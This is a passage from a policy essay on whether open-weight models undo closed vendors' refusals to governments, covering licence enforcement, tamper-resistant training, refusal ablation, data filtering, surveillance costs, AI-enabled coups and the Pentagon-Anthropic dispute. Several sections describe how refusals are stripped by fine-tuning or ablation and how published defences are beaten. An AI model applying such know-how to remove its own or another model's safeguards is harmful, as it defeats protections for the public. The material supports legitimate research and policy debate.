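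From Washington's point of view, the ban had restricted the wrong users. The Chinese researchers did not ask for permission, while Lockheed Martin had good reason to wait for it because it has lawyers, shareholders and a reputation to protect.

### Why developers rarely enforce their terms

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reported that no AI developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use. Some had suspended accounts, which has no effect on a downloaded copy of a model. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that many of these terms would survive a legal challenge in the United States.

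Henderson and Lemley's main argument is that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process sets the weights. The weights also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. A developer could reply that copyright protects a program's machine code, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code is translated from something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This is a prediction about how courts would rule, but it matters a great deal for open-weight licences.

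Developers normally enforce open-source licences through copyright. Copying the software without permission is illegal, and a user who breaks the licence's conditions loses that permission. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission to copy them, so the developer can't stop them by withdrawing it.

The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, whether or not they should. A government that downloaded a stripped version of Llama from a stranger might never have agreed to Meta's terms. Federal copyright law can also override contracts that try to create something like a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be more likely to survive such a challenge than bans on building competing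 models, because courts may see the former as protecting the public rather than controlling copying.

Before suing anyone, a developer has to find out that someone broke the terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) argues that developers need better ways to tell whether users comply. It cites figures in which the share of models with licences that restrict how they can be used rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. A military can hide violations more easily than most users can, because it works on closed networks and classifies what it does. Meta learned of ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper.

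A developer that discovered a breach by a foreign army would need a court willing to act. US law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, with exceptions such as commercial activity. Chinese courts are very unlikely to order the PLA to delete a model. DeepSeek's 2023 licence gave exclusive jurisdiction to the courts in its home city, Hangzhou, so the company would have had to sue either the PLA or the US Army there. Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to calculate damages, because the developer gave the model away for free.

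### A developer against its own government

In the United States, a copyright owner can sue the federal government for infringement but can't get a court order to stop it. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, the owner's only remedy is a claim in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner has three years to bring the claim.

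Contractors get the same protection if they act for the government with its authorisation or consent. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the protection to the First World War. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that patent owners could sue companies building warships to the Navy's detailed specifications, and within months Congress changed the law to stop such suits from interrupting military production.

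In a recent case, two inventors sued AeroVironment, a subcontractor that built NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, for infringing their patent on a drone with rotating wings. They lost because AeroVironment had done the work for the government and with its consent, which left them only a claim against the government.

The copyright rule follows the same pattern. Suppose the Pentagon hired a contractor to strip Llama of its refusals for a use Meta had not approved. If Meta sued the contractor for copyright infringement, the contractor could argue that Meta had to sue the United States instead. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* explains that contracts have no standard clause giving consent to copyright infringement, so a contractor usually has to show that a contracting officer directed the work. A contractor that used the model on its own initiative might not have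 this defense.

Meta's compensation might be small because it charges nothing for the model, though the statute guarantees at least the minimum statutory damages, normally $750 for each work. The statute excludes claims that arise abroad, which could leave the developer without a remedy for copying at an overseas base. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright does not cover weights, the developer has no claim under the statute. It could try a contract claim, but that would normally go to the same court and also lead to money rather than an order to stop.

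An open-weight developer therefore has much less influence over its own government than a closed vendor does. Anthropic could withhold its next model from the Pentagon alone, whereas Meta would have to withhold its next weights from the public as well.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave the decision to companies' terms. A practical advantage is that a law against a certain kind of surveillance applies to a government agency whether it uses Claude, Llama or a copy of Kimi K3 stripped of refusals, although someone still has to enforce it.

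### Training that resists removal

Since a licence can't keep refusals in a model, some researchers have tried to make them physically harder to remove. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tamper-resistant training, which rehearses the attack in advance. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes and checks how the attacked copy behaves. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

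R(θ) + λ × average of H(attack(θ))

Here R(θ) measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and H measures how harmful the attacked copy is. λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance. The developer averages over many simulated attacks, hoping that the model will also resist attacks that were not simulated.

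Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat had lost most of its refusals after six. But later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested defences of this kind and found that small changes to an attack, such as a different random seed, could be enough to break them. A defence can resist the attacks its designers simulated and still be weak against very similar ones.

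In 2026, researchers still disagreed about how to measure resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, because each group had chosen its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker, and measures of success. It tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched systematically for the settings that made each attack work best, as a determined attacker would. In May, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that simple attacks could get past defences against harmful fine-tuning.

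Even a good defence of this kind mainly raises the attacker's costs. Henderson, who has worked on such defences, accepts that someone with unlimited resources and full access to the weights can always break them. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 2 model to remove its refusals cost less than $200 in 2023. A defence that made this a thousand times more expensive would bring the cost to less than $200,000. That would deter most individuals, but it is less than 0.1% of the ceiling on the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic. A state can also make as many attempts as it likes on its own copies, and only one has to succeed.

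Other researchers have designed refusals to withstand directional ablation, which deletes the signal linked to refusing. In 2025 Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give longer refusals that explain the problem with a request before declining it. This spreads the signal over many tokens instead of concentrating it in the few that make up a typical refusal's stock opening phrase, which makes it harder to find and delete. After ablation, their models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

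The models tested had at most seven billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Kimi K3. The defence also addresses only ablation, so a government could remove refusals by fine-tuning instead. Mistral-Large's refusals, for example, survived ablation but not other techniques.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

The UK AI Security Institute's finding that filtering training data makes models more resistant to hostile fine-tuning comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. To remove knowledge related to biological weapons, the researchers flagged training documents using a list of suspect terms, had an AI classifier check them, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data.

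The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Restoring missing knowledge through fine-tuning is much harder than removing refusals. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a few examples can bring it out, but a filtered model has to learn the subject.

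A state is better placed than most attackers to get around filtering. Filtered models can still use information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool, and a government with a biological defence programme already has specialists and documents. It could also train the model on more than 300 million tokens if it had them. Filtering would be a bigger obstacle to an individual who doesn't know which documents to look for.

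Later attempts on much larger models, including the one on gpt-oss and Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, have been less encouraging. Hacking data is hard to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can already do part of the work of exploiting it.

Most government work overlaps with ordinary tasks even more. An intelligence agency that wants a model to sort intercepted messages needs it to translate them, recognise names and places, work out who is arranging to meet whom, and put the important messages first. A company that sorts customer complaints needs the same skills. A filter can find documents about making a pathogen more dangerous because they are fairly rare and use distinctive terms. But a model learns to read other people's messages from novels, emails, news reports and nearly everything else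 in its training data, so there is no comparable set of documents to filter out.

### Restricting the weights

A government could try to stop dangerous weights from circulating. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, considered requiring developers to release models in stages, widening access only after assessing the risks. It also considered having an agency approve a model's licence before the developer published the weights. It recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open models at that time.

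By July 2026, the debate in Washington had moved to Chinese models. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, published the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, explains why the US government might find it hard to ban the use of such a model. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and expert on export controls, has argued that the law might treat a download as an exempt transfer of "information". Many of the government's powers apply to services and other transactions, and downloading a free file may not count as a transaction.

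Moonshot's new licence could make some uses easier to block. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year, including nearly every large cloud company, need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies linked to a "foreign adversary", and such an agreement is clearly a transaction. The US government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for US companies to sign these agreements.

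These measures would mainly affect people who rent the model. Users who download Kimi K3 and run it internally need no agreement, and that includes governments with their own machines. The US government can order its agencies not to use Chinese weights, but it has no authority over the PLA or a ministry in a third country.

### The case for publishing weights

Defenders of open release argue that restrictions would reduce American influence without stopping anyone. Clegg predicted in 2024 that one open model would become a world standard, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not". If American companies stayed out, he argued, the standard would come from China or another competitor. He also listed benefits for governments, such as lower costs and the ability to run a model in their own data centres.

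Meta also argued that AI becomes safer when millions of people can examine it. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, said at the time that their technology was too powerful and too easy to misuse to release openly, according to Deccan Herald. Being able to run open-weight models themselves helped CAISI, CrowdStrike and academic researchers find political slant, security flaws and weak refusals in them, but the same access lets others remove the refusals.

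Clegg had a commercial interest in the argument, and Meta has since become less committed to it, keeping its Muse Spark model closed. Still, part of his prediction has come true, as Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. That makes an American restriction less effective than it would have been in 2023, when Llama 2 was the best model anyone could download.

### Other suppliers

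If the United States had banned the publication of American model weights in early December 2026, most foreign governments would have lost very little, because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese. The loss of Amazon's Ergo would have affected only governments that avoid Chinese models, and any that had already downloaded it could have kept using it.

A Chinese ban would do more, because it would remove the leading supplier. Other governments would switch to Ergo and lose almost three months. The PLA would lose much less if Beijing pressed the developers to supply it privately. If both countries imposed bans, governments could turn to developers such as Mistral in France or the makers of Solar Open 2 in South Korea, but those developers' models would probably be weaker. Unless they caught up, the gap would then widen, a result that neither country could achieve alone.

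Each developer has its own reasons to keep publishing. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Releasing weights made Moonshot known in the United States. It also helps the company reach customers who won't send their data to China, and lets other companies serve users Moonshot lacks the chips to serve. But the models are very expensive to train, and anyone can use them without paying. Alibaba has responded by offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, while Moonshot has kept publishing weights and asked companies that resell access to pay.

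## Whether closed-model refusals still matter

Licences and safety training do little to restrain a state that holds a model's weights, so a closed vendor's refusal may seem pointless. Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), although he supports Anthropic's stand. He imagines that by 2027 the leading closed models can run mass surveillance, and every company that makes them refuses to sell them for that purpose. About a year later, he argues, the government could use an equally good open model, which would easily be smart enough to monitor camera feeds.

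### Four premises

Patel's argument depends on four premises:

1. The state can get and run the weights of a capable model.
2. It can remove the model's refusals cheaply.
3. The resulting model is nearly as capable as the closed one.
4. The task requires nothing that this model can't do.

If all four are true, a state that meets a refusal does the same thing with a different model, whether a company declined the contract or a model declined the request.

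Almost any state can download the weights, but fewer can run the largest models well. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, said in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that even a very strong open model "almost doesn't matter" to someone who lacks the tools and expertise to turn it into a system like Claude. He guessed that running such a model would take 80 machines and $100,000 a day. That may be right for a service with many users, but a small intelligence unit could run Kimi K3 on two to four machines.

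The second premise holds for nearly every state. States that lack the skills to remove a model's refusals can download one with the refusals already removed, and the leading Chinese models attempt many hacking tasks even when unedited.

How much capability a state loses by switching depends on which models it could otherwise have used. Most governments would fall a few months behind the public closed models, and perhaps lose some accuracy when they removed the refusals. The US National Security Agency (NSA) would lose more because it has special access to Mythos. In March 2026 Ball and Lambert both expected the gap between open and closed models to widen, since American developers' advantages in chips, data and talent build on one another. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025, but Ball was forecasting five years ahead.

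The fourth premise is the hardest to judge because whether it holds depends so much on the task. Ball thinks India would be making a bad bet by running its economy on weaker open models. But he also suspects that much of what consumers do with AI is "glorified Google search", and doubts that better models can improve it much. Government tasks vary just as widely, with some needing only a model that is good enough and others needing one that is better than an opponent's.

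### Sorting messages to find dissidents

Suppose a government wants to read its citizens' messages and identify the people who are organising against it. This task doesn't get harder as closed models improve. If open-weight models lag the best closed models by L months, an open-weight model will be good enough for the job L months after the first closed model is. A vendor's refusal therefore delays the government once, by L months. Later closed models might do the job more accurately, but the government can do it without them.

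Open-weight models can probably do a crude version of this job already, since they can translate, summarise and extract names. Surveillance has often been limited by the number of people available to read what the state collects. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that the US Treasury's financial crimes office receives about 4 million suspicious activity reports a year and reads almost none of them. If each report were 5,000 tokens long, a year's reports would total 20 billion tokens. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's spring 2026 list price of $1.74 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $35,000.

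Video is more expensive. Patel estimates that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras. An open model that processed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame, would use about 3.2 billion tokens per camera per year. At $0.10 per million tokens, monitoring all the cameras would cost just over $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would cut the annual cost to about $3 million by 2030. His estimate leaves out the cost of collecting footage from the cameras' many owners, which could be harder than analysing it.

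The less a government cares about mistakes, the worse the model it can use. If 1,000 of 10 million people are organisers, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100,000 people by mistake, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% would flag about 10,000. A government that has to justify each arrest to an independent court would have good reason to want the better model, while one willing to harass 100,000 people could make do with the worse one. The argument that open-weight models can replace restricted ones is therefore strongest for the governments that most people would least want to have the technology.

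The people under surveillance can also adapt. If they use coded language, or have an AI model rewrite their messages to look innocent, the government needs a model that can detect the hidden meaning, and surveillance becomes partly a contest between the two sides. Patel would like AI to help citizens check the government as much as it helps the government watch them. He doubts it will, because AI multiplies the power people already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on force.

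### Hacking an opponent that keeps improving

In a contest, a lag can matter however capable models become. Suppose the best closed model becomes able to find a certain software flaw today, and the target takes P months to find and fix it using that model. An attacker with the same model can exploit the flaw for up to P months, while an attacker whose open-weight model lags by L months has at most P − L months.

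With a lag of six months, a vendor's refusal cuts the exposure of a target that needs a year to fix the flaw from twelve months to six. A target that needs only four months fixes it two months before the attacker can find it. The UK AI Security Institute calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. They benefit only if they have access to the best closed models and act on what those models find.

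These examples assume that the attacker has nobody skilled enough to find the flaw without AI, and that the target has a frontier model. If two neighbouring states both rely on Kimi, neither lags behind the other, and a government fighting insurgents who have no advanced AI might lose nothing by giving up closed models.

The United States would lose a great deal by switching to open-weight models. Its closed models are ahead of anything its rivals can download, but its rivals could use the same open-weight models. The NSA kept using Mythos despite the government's ban on Anthropic, which fits this account.

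| State | Sorting citizens' messages | Hacking a target that uses the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Open weights are probably enough | It would give up its lead over rivals |
| China | Domestic open weights are probably enough | Months behind, unless developers supply stronger private models |
| Other states that accept Chinese weights | Probably enough, if they have some engineers | Months behind, but slow targets remain exposed |
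| States that reject Chinese weights | Probably enough, with more errors | Further behind |
| States with few skilled staff | Possible with a smaller model | They would need outside help |

### Time, people and traces

A closed model's refusals can give legislatures, as well as cyber defenders, time to act before open models catch up. In those months, a legislature could ban a form of surveillance or require a warrant for it. But legislatures often take longer than that, and open models have probably already caught up on basic message sorting.

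Running its own model also forces a state to involve more of its own people. It needs engineers to install and test the model, officials to buy the chips and often a contractor to supply them. Any of these people could object or talk to a journalist. Patel cites the East German border guards who would not fire on the crowds in 1989. Buying equipment also leaves records. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek comes from the military's purchasing notices.

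This is a weak check on a determined security service. A few dozen engineers could do work that once required thousands of readers, and the service can choose engineers it trusts. The NSA's secret collection of Americans' phone records, which Patel also discusses, is evidence both for and against this. Many people must have known about the programme, and it ran for years, but Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013.

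When a vendor agrees to do government work, it also brings in employees who might object. Axios notes that Google dropped Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after an internal fight in 2018. If a government moves the same work to its own machines, it replaces employees who can protest in public with officials who may go to prison for leaking. A vendor's refusal could therefore reduce the number of people who know about the work and are free to speak about it.

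### Denying the best models to people seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, possibly including a head of state, could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop them if enough refused. If AI systems could do those jobs, the group would need far fewer people. The systems might be loyal only to the leader, openly or in secret, or the group might have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and strategic planning. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build models that refuse to help with coups, and want several independent institutions to have access to the strongest capabilities.

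Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company tries to train into Claude. A passage quoted in the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". *Claude's Constitution* also says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it is unclear how much of it applies to Claude Gov.

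A model can refuse to help with a coup only if it recognises that a request is part of one. Conspirators could divide the work into ordinary-looking requests for staff lists, transport plans and draft announcements. The hackers behind LameHug did something similar when they gave Qwen instructions that looked like routine system administration.

Open-weight models' lag of several months behind closed ones could matter in a coup. A faction with a stripped open-weight model might face loyal officials and companies that have better closed models, and it would be at a disadvantage in anything that depends on outplanning or outhacking them. This is the strongest case for closed-model refusals, but it holds only if those officials and companies keep their access to the better models. A president who controls the government's contracts might be able to cut that access off.

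Closed-model refusals would do less to stop a leader who already commands the armed forces and needs only obedient systems. Guarding a television station or checking papers at a roadblock doesn't require the world's best model. If robots could do such jobs, an open-weight model stripped of refusals might be good enough to run them. Armies still depend on human soldiers, so this is a concern about future systems.

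Publishing weights reduces one of the dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups* but increases another. CSET notes that open models make it less likely that a few companies will hold excessive power over the AI industry. Ball calls open weights an "insurance policy" for citizens who may one day need AI that their government can't take away. But a dictator can also modify an open model to make it loyal to himself.

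### Setting a norm

Patel defends Anthropic's refusal mainly because it sets a precedent. He points out that Americans have no constitutional privacy protection for data they share with banks, phone carriers and email providers, and that the government can buy it in bulk. He argues that once AI can analyse all this data, the remaining barrier is the "political expectation that this is just not something we do here".

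The substitution argument does not defeat this reply, because the public can object to mass surveillance whichever model the government uses. Some evidence suggests that Americans support limits on military use of AI. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more government oversight of AI, cites a YouGov/Economist poll on the subject. Americans were almost twice as likely to say that companies should be able to restrict military use as to say that the military should be free to use the tools however it wants. OpenAI also agreed to further protections against domestic surveillance after the public criticised its contract with the Pentagon.

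But a norm restrains only officials who fear exposure and think the public can punish them. It would do little to restrain a Chinese intelligence service, and the NSA's phone-records programme shows that officials in a democracy can interpret the law in secret. AI companies also differ in what they allow, and xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" while Anthropic was refusing it.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, objects that companies shouldn't set such norms. According to Wiblin, Luckey argues that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. He thinks elected leaders should make those decisions. Wiblin accepts that this could be a reason for the government to change suppliers, but replies that making people work on projects they oppose, under threat of crushing retaliation,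 is itself undemocratic.

Patel likewise thinks the department could reasonably have dropped Anthropic, since no military can let a contractor hold a "kill switch" on technology it relies on. All three men agree that the government may look for another supplier, but they disagree about whether it may punish the company that turned it down. A good substitute makes it easier for the government to drop the company without punishing it.

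### What a vendor gives up by refusing

When a vendor refuses, the government may switch to a system that no outsider monitors. This would be a serious loss if the vendor had been monitoring use closely, as Anthropic does on its own servers.

Anthropic had much less oversight of its American military customers. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had no access to the department's prompts and could not change a deployed model. That agrees with the District Court's findings on Claude Gov. In February 2026, one anonymous source told Axios that Anthropic did have visibility into the model's use, but another doubted it. If the court was right, the department escaped little outside monitoring by dropping Claude. An open-weight model would still have freed the department from its contract with Anthropic and from any refusals the department trained away.

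OpenAI chose to rely more on its models' safeguards than on its contract to limit military use, at least for unclassified work. Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal* reports that the company was comfortable with "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil because it had already built so many safeguards into its models. A vendor that accepts these terms can still influence how the military uses AI through its models' behaviour.

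That influence may not last, because a customer can bargain over model behaviour too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained in January about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and the Pentagon later sought OpenAI models that rarely refuse. If a vendor keeps removing safeguards to remain a supplier, its military model may eventually refuse no more than an open-weight model stripped of refusals.

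Anthropic lost the Department of Defense as a customer because of its refusal. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department was replacing Claude with frontier models tuned for military use. Anthropic does not control how its competitors tune those models. Smaller companies also gained. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes defence start-ups suddenly getting calls from generals and combatant commanders.

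Anthropic might have had more influence if it had stayed, for example by advising on which weapons its models were too unreliable to control. But it would have had to accept that the department could ignore the advice. A vendor has little bargaining power if it will never leave, but once it leaves, it has none with that customer until the customer wants it back.

### How substitutes affect coercion

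A government can try to force a vendor to supply its model or punish the vendor for refusing. A simple calculation can show that a good substitute for the model has opposite effects on these two forms of coercion.

Let G be the extra value to the government of the closed model over its best substitute, p the chance that compulsion works, and C the legal and political harm to the government from either compulsion or punishment. Compulsion is then worth pG − C. If the government punishes the vendor and loses its model, it gives up G but gains D, the value of frightening other vendors into agreement, so punishment is worth D − C − G.

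The table uses invented values, with p = 0.5, C = 20 and D = 40.

| | Good substitute (G = 10) | Poor substitute (G = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Force the vendor to supply | 5 − 20 = −15 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Punish the vendor | 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 − 60 = −40 |

A government with a good substitute has little reason to seize the model or compel the company to supply it, but it can punish the company without much harm to itself. If the substitute is poor, punishing the company would hurt the government too much, and compulsion becomes more attractive.

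Commentary on the Anthropic dispute mostly addresses the first possibility. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that this kind of pressure starts only when a government relies on a tool it can't easily replace. Claude fit that description in the weeks before the break, when it was the only leading model on the military's classified systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written while the threats were pending, lists use of the Defense Production Act as an expected consequence of refusal.

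The government did not follow through on compelling Anthropic, possibly because it had substitutes for Claude, but it still banned Claude and punished the company on the day OpenAI signed its own agreement. President Trump wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it," according to Built In. Within weeks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told a defence conference that having "one primary provider" had been a problem and that the leading models might become more interchangeable over time, Breaking Defense reported.

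Punishing Anthropic could also influence its competitors, which is the value D in the calculation. During the dispute, one person involved acknowledged to Axios that it was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anger probably also played a part, since the District Court in California found that officials were retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

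A vendor with an irreplaceable model may also get a better deal. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that models about to be released were likely to make the government more eager for some agreement with Anthropic. The exception for Mythos also suggests that such vendors have leverage. The government might not get a company's next model through compulsion, because the company's engineers have to train it and some might resign or work slowly, which lowers p in the calculation.

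Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks a powerful enough vendor can't avoid a clash with the state. He called Anthropic's position "intolerable and misaligned with reality", though he accepted its concerns were legitimate. As Wiblin summarises the argument, no government will tolerate a private company whose technology could rival its military, so the company must submit or expect the state to try to destroy it.

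Wiblin replies that even if this predicts how states behave, it doesn't justify the behaviour. He also doubts that it explains the Pentagon's actions. He argues that a government afraid of private AI power would have tried to control the whole industry instead of singling out one company over its contract terms.

Thompson's prediction could still prove right if closed models pull far ahead. A large lead increases the damage a vendor can do by refusing, but it also increases what the government could gain by taking control. Ball worries that Washington could nationalise the leading laboratories, which he says could be one of the most tyrannical acts in the country's history, though he doubts it will happen. Good open-weight models make nationalisation less tempting for uses such as surveillance, where an older model is enough, but less so for hacking or military planning, where the government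 wants the best model.

Foreign governments can't easily compel an American company. Ball says their officials already fear that a US president could switch off public services that rely on American closed models, and that the treatment of Anthropic gave them more reason to worry. If Washington coerces its vendors into supplying their best models, other countries may stop buying those models and use open-weight ones instead.
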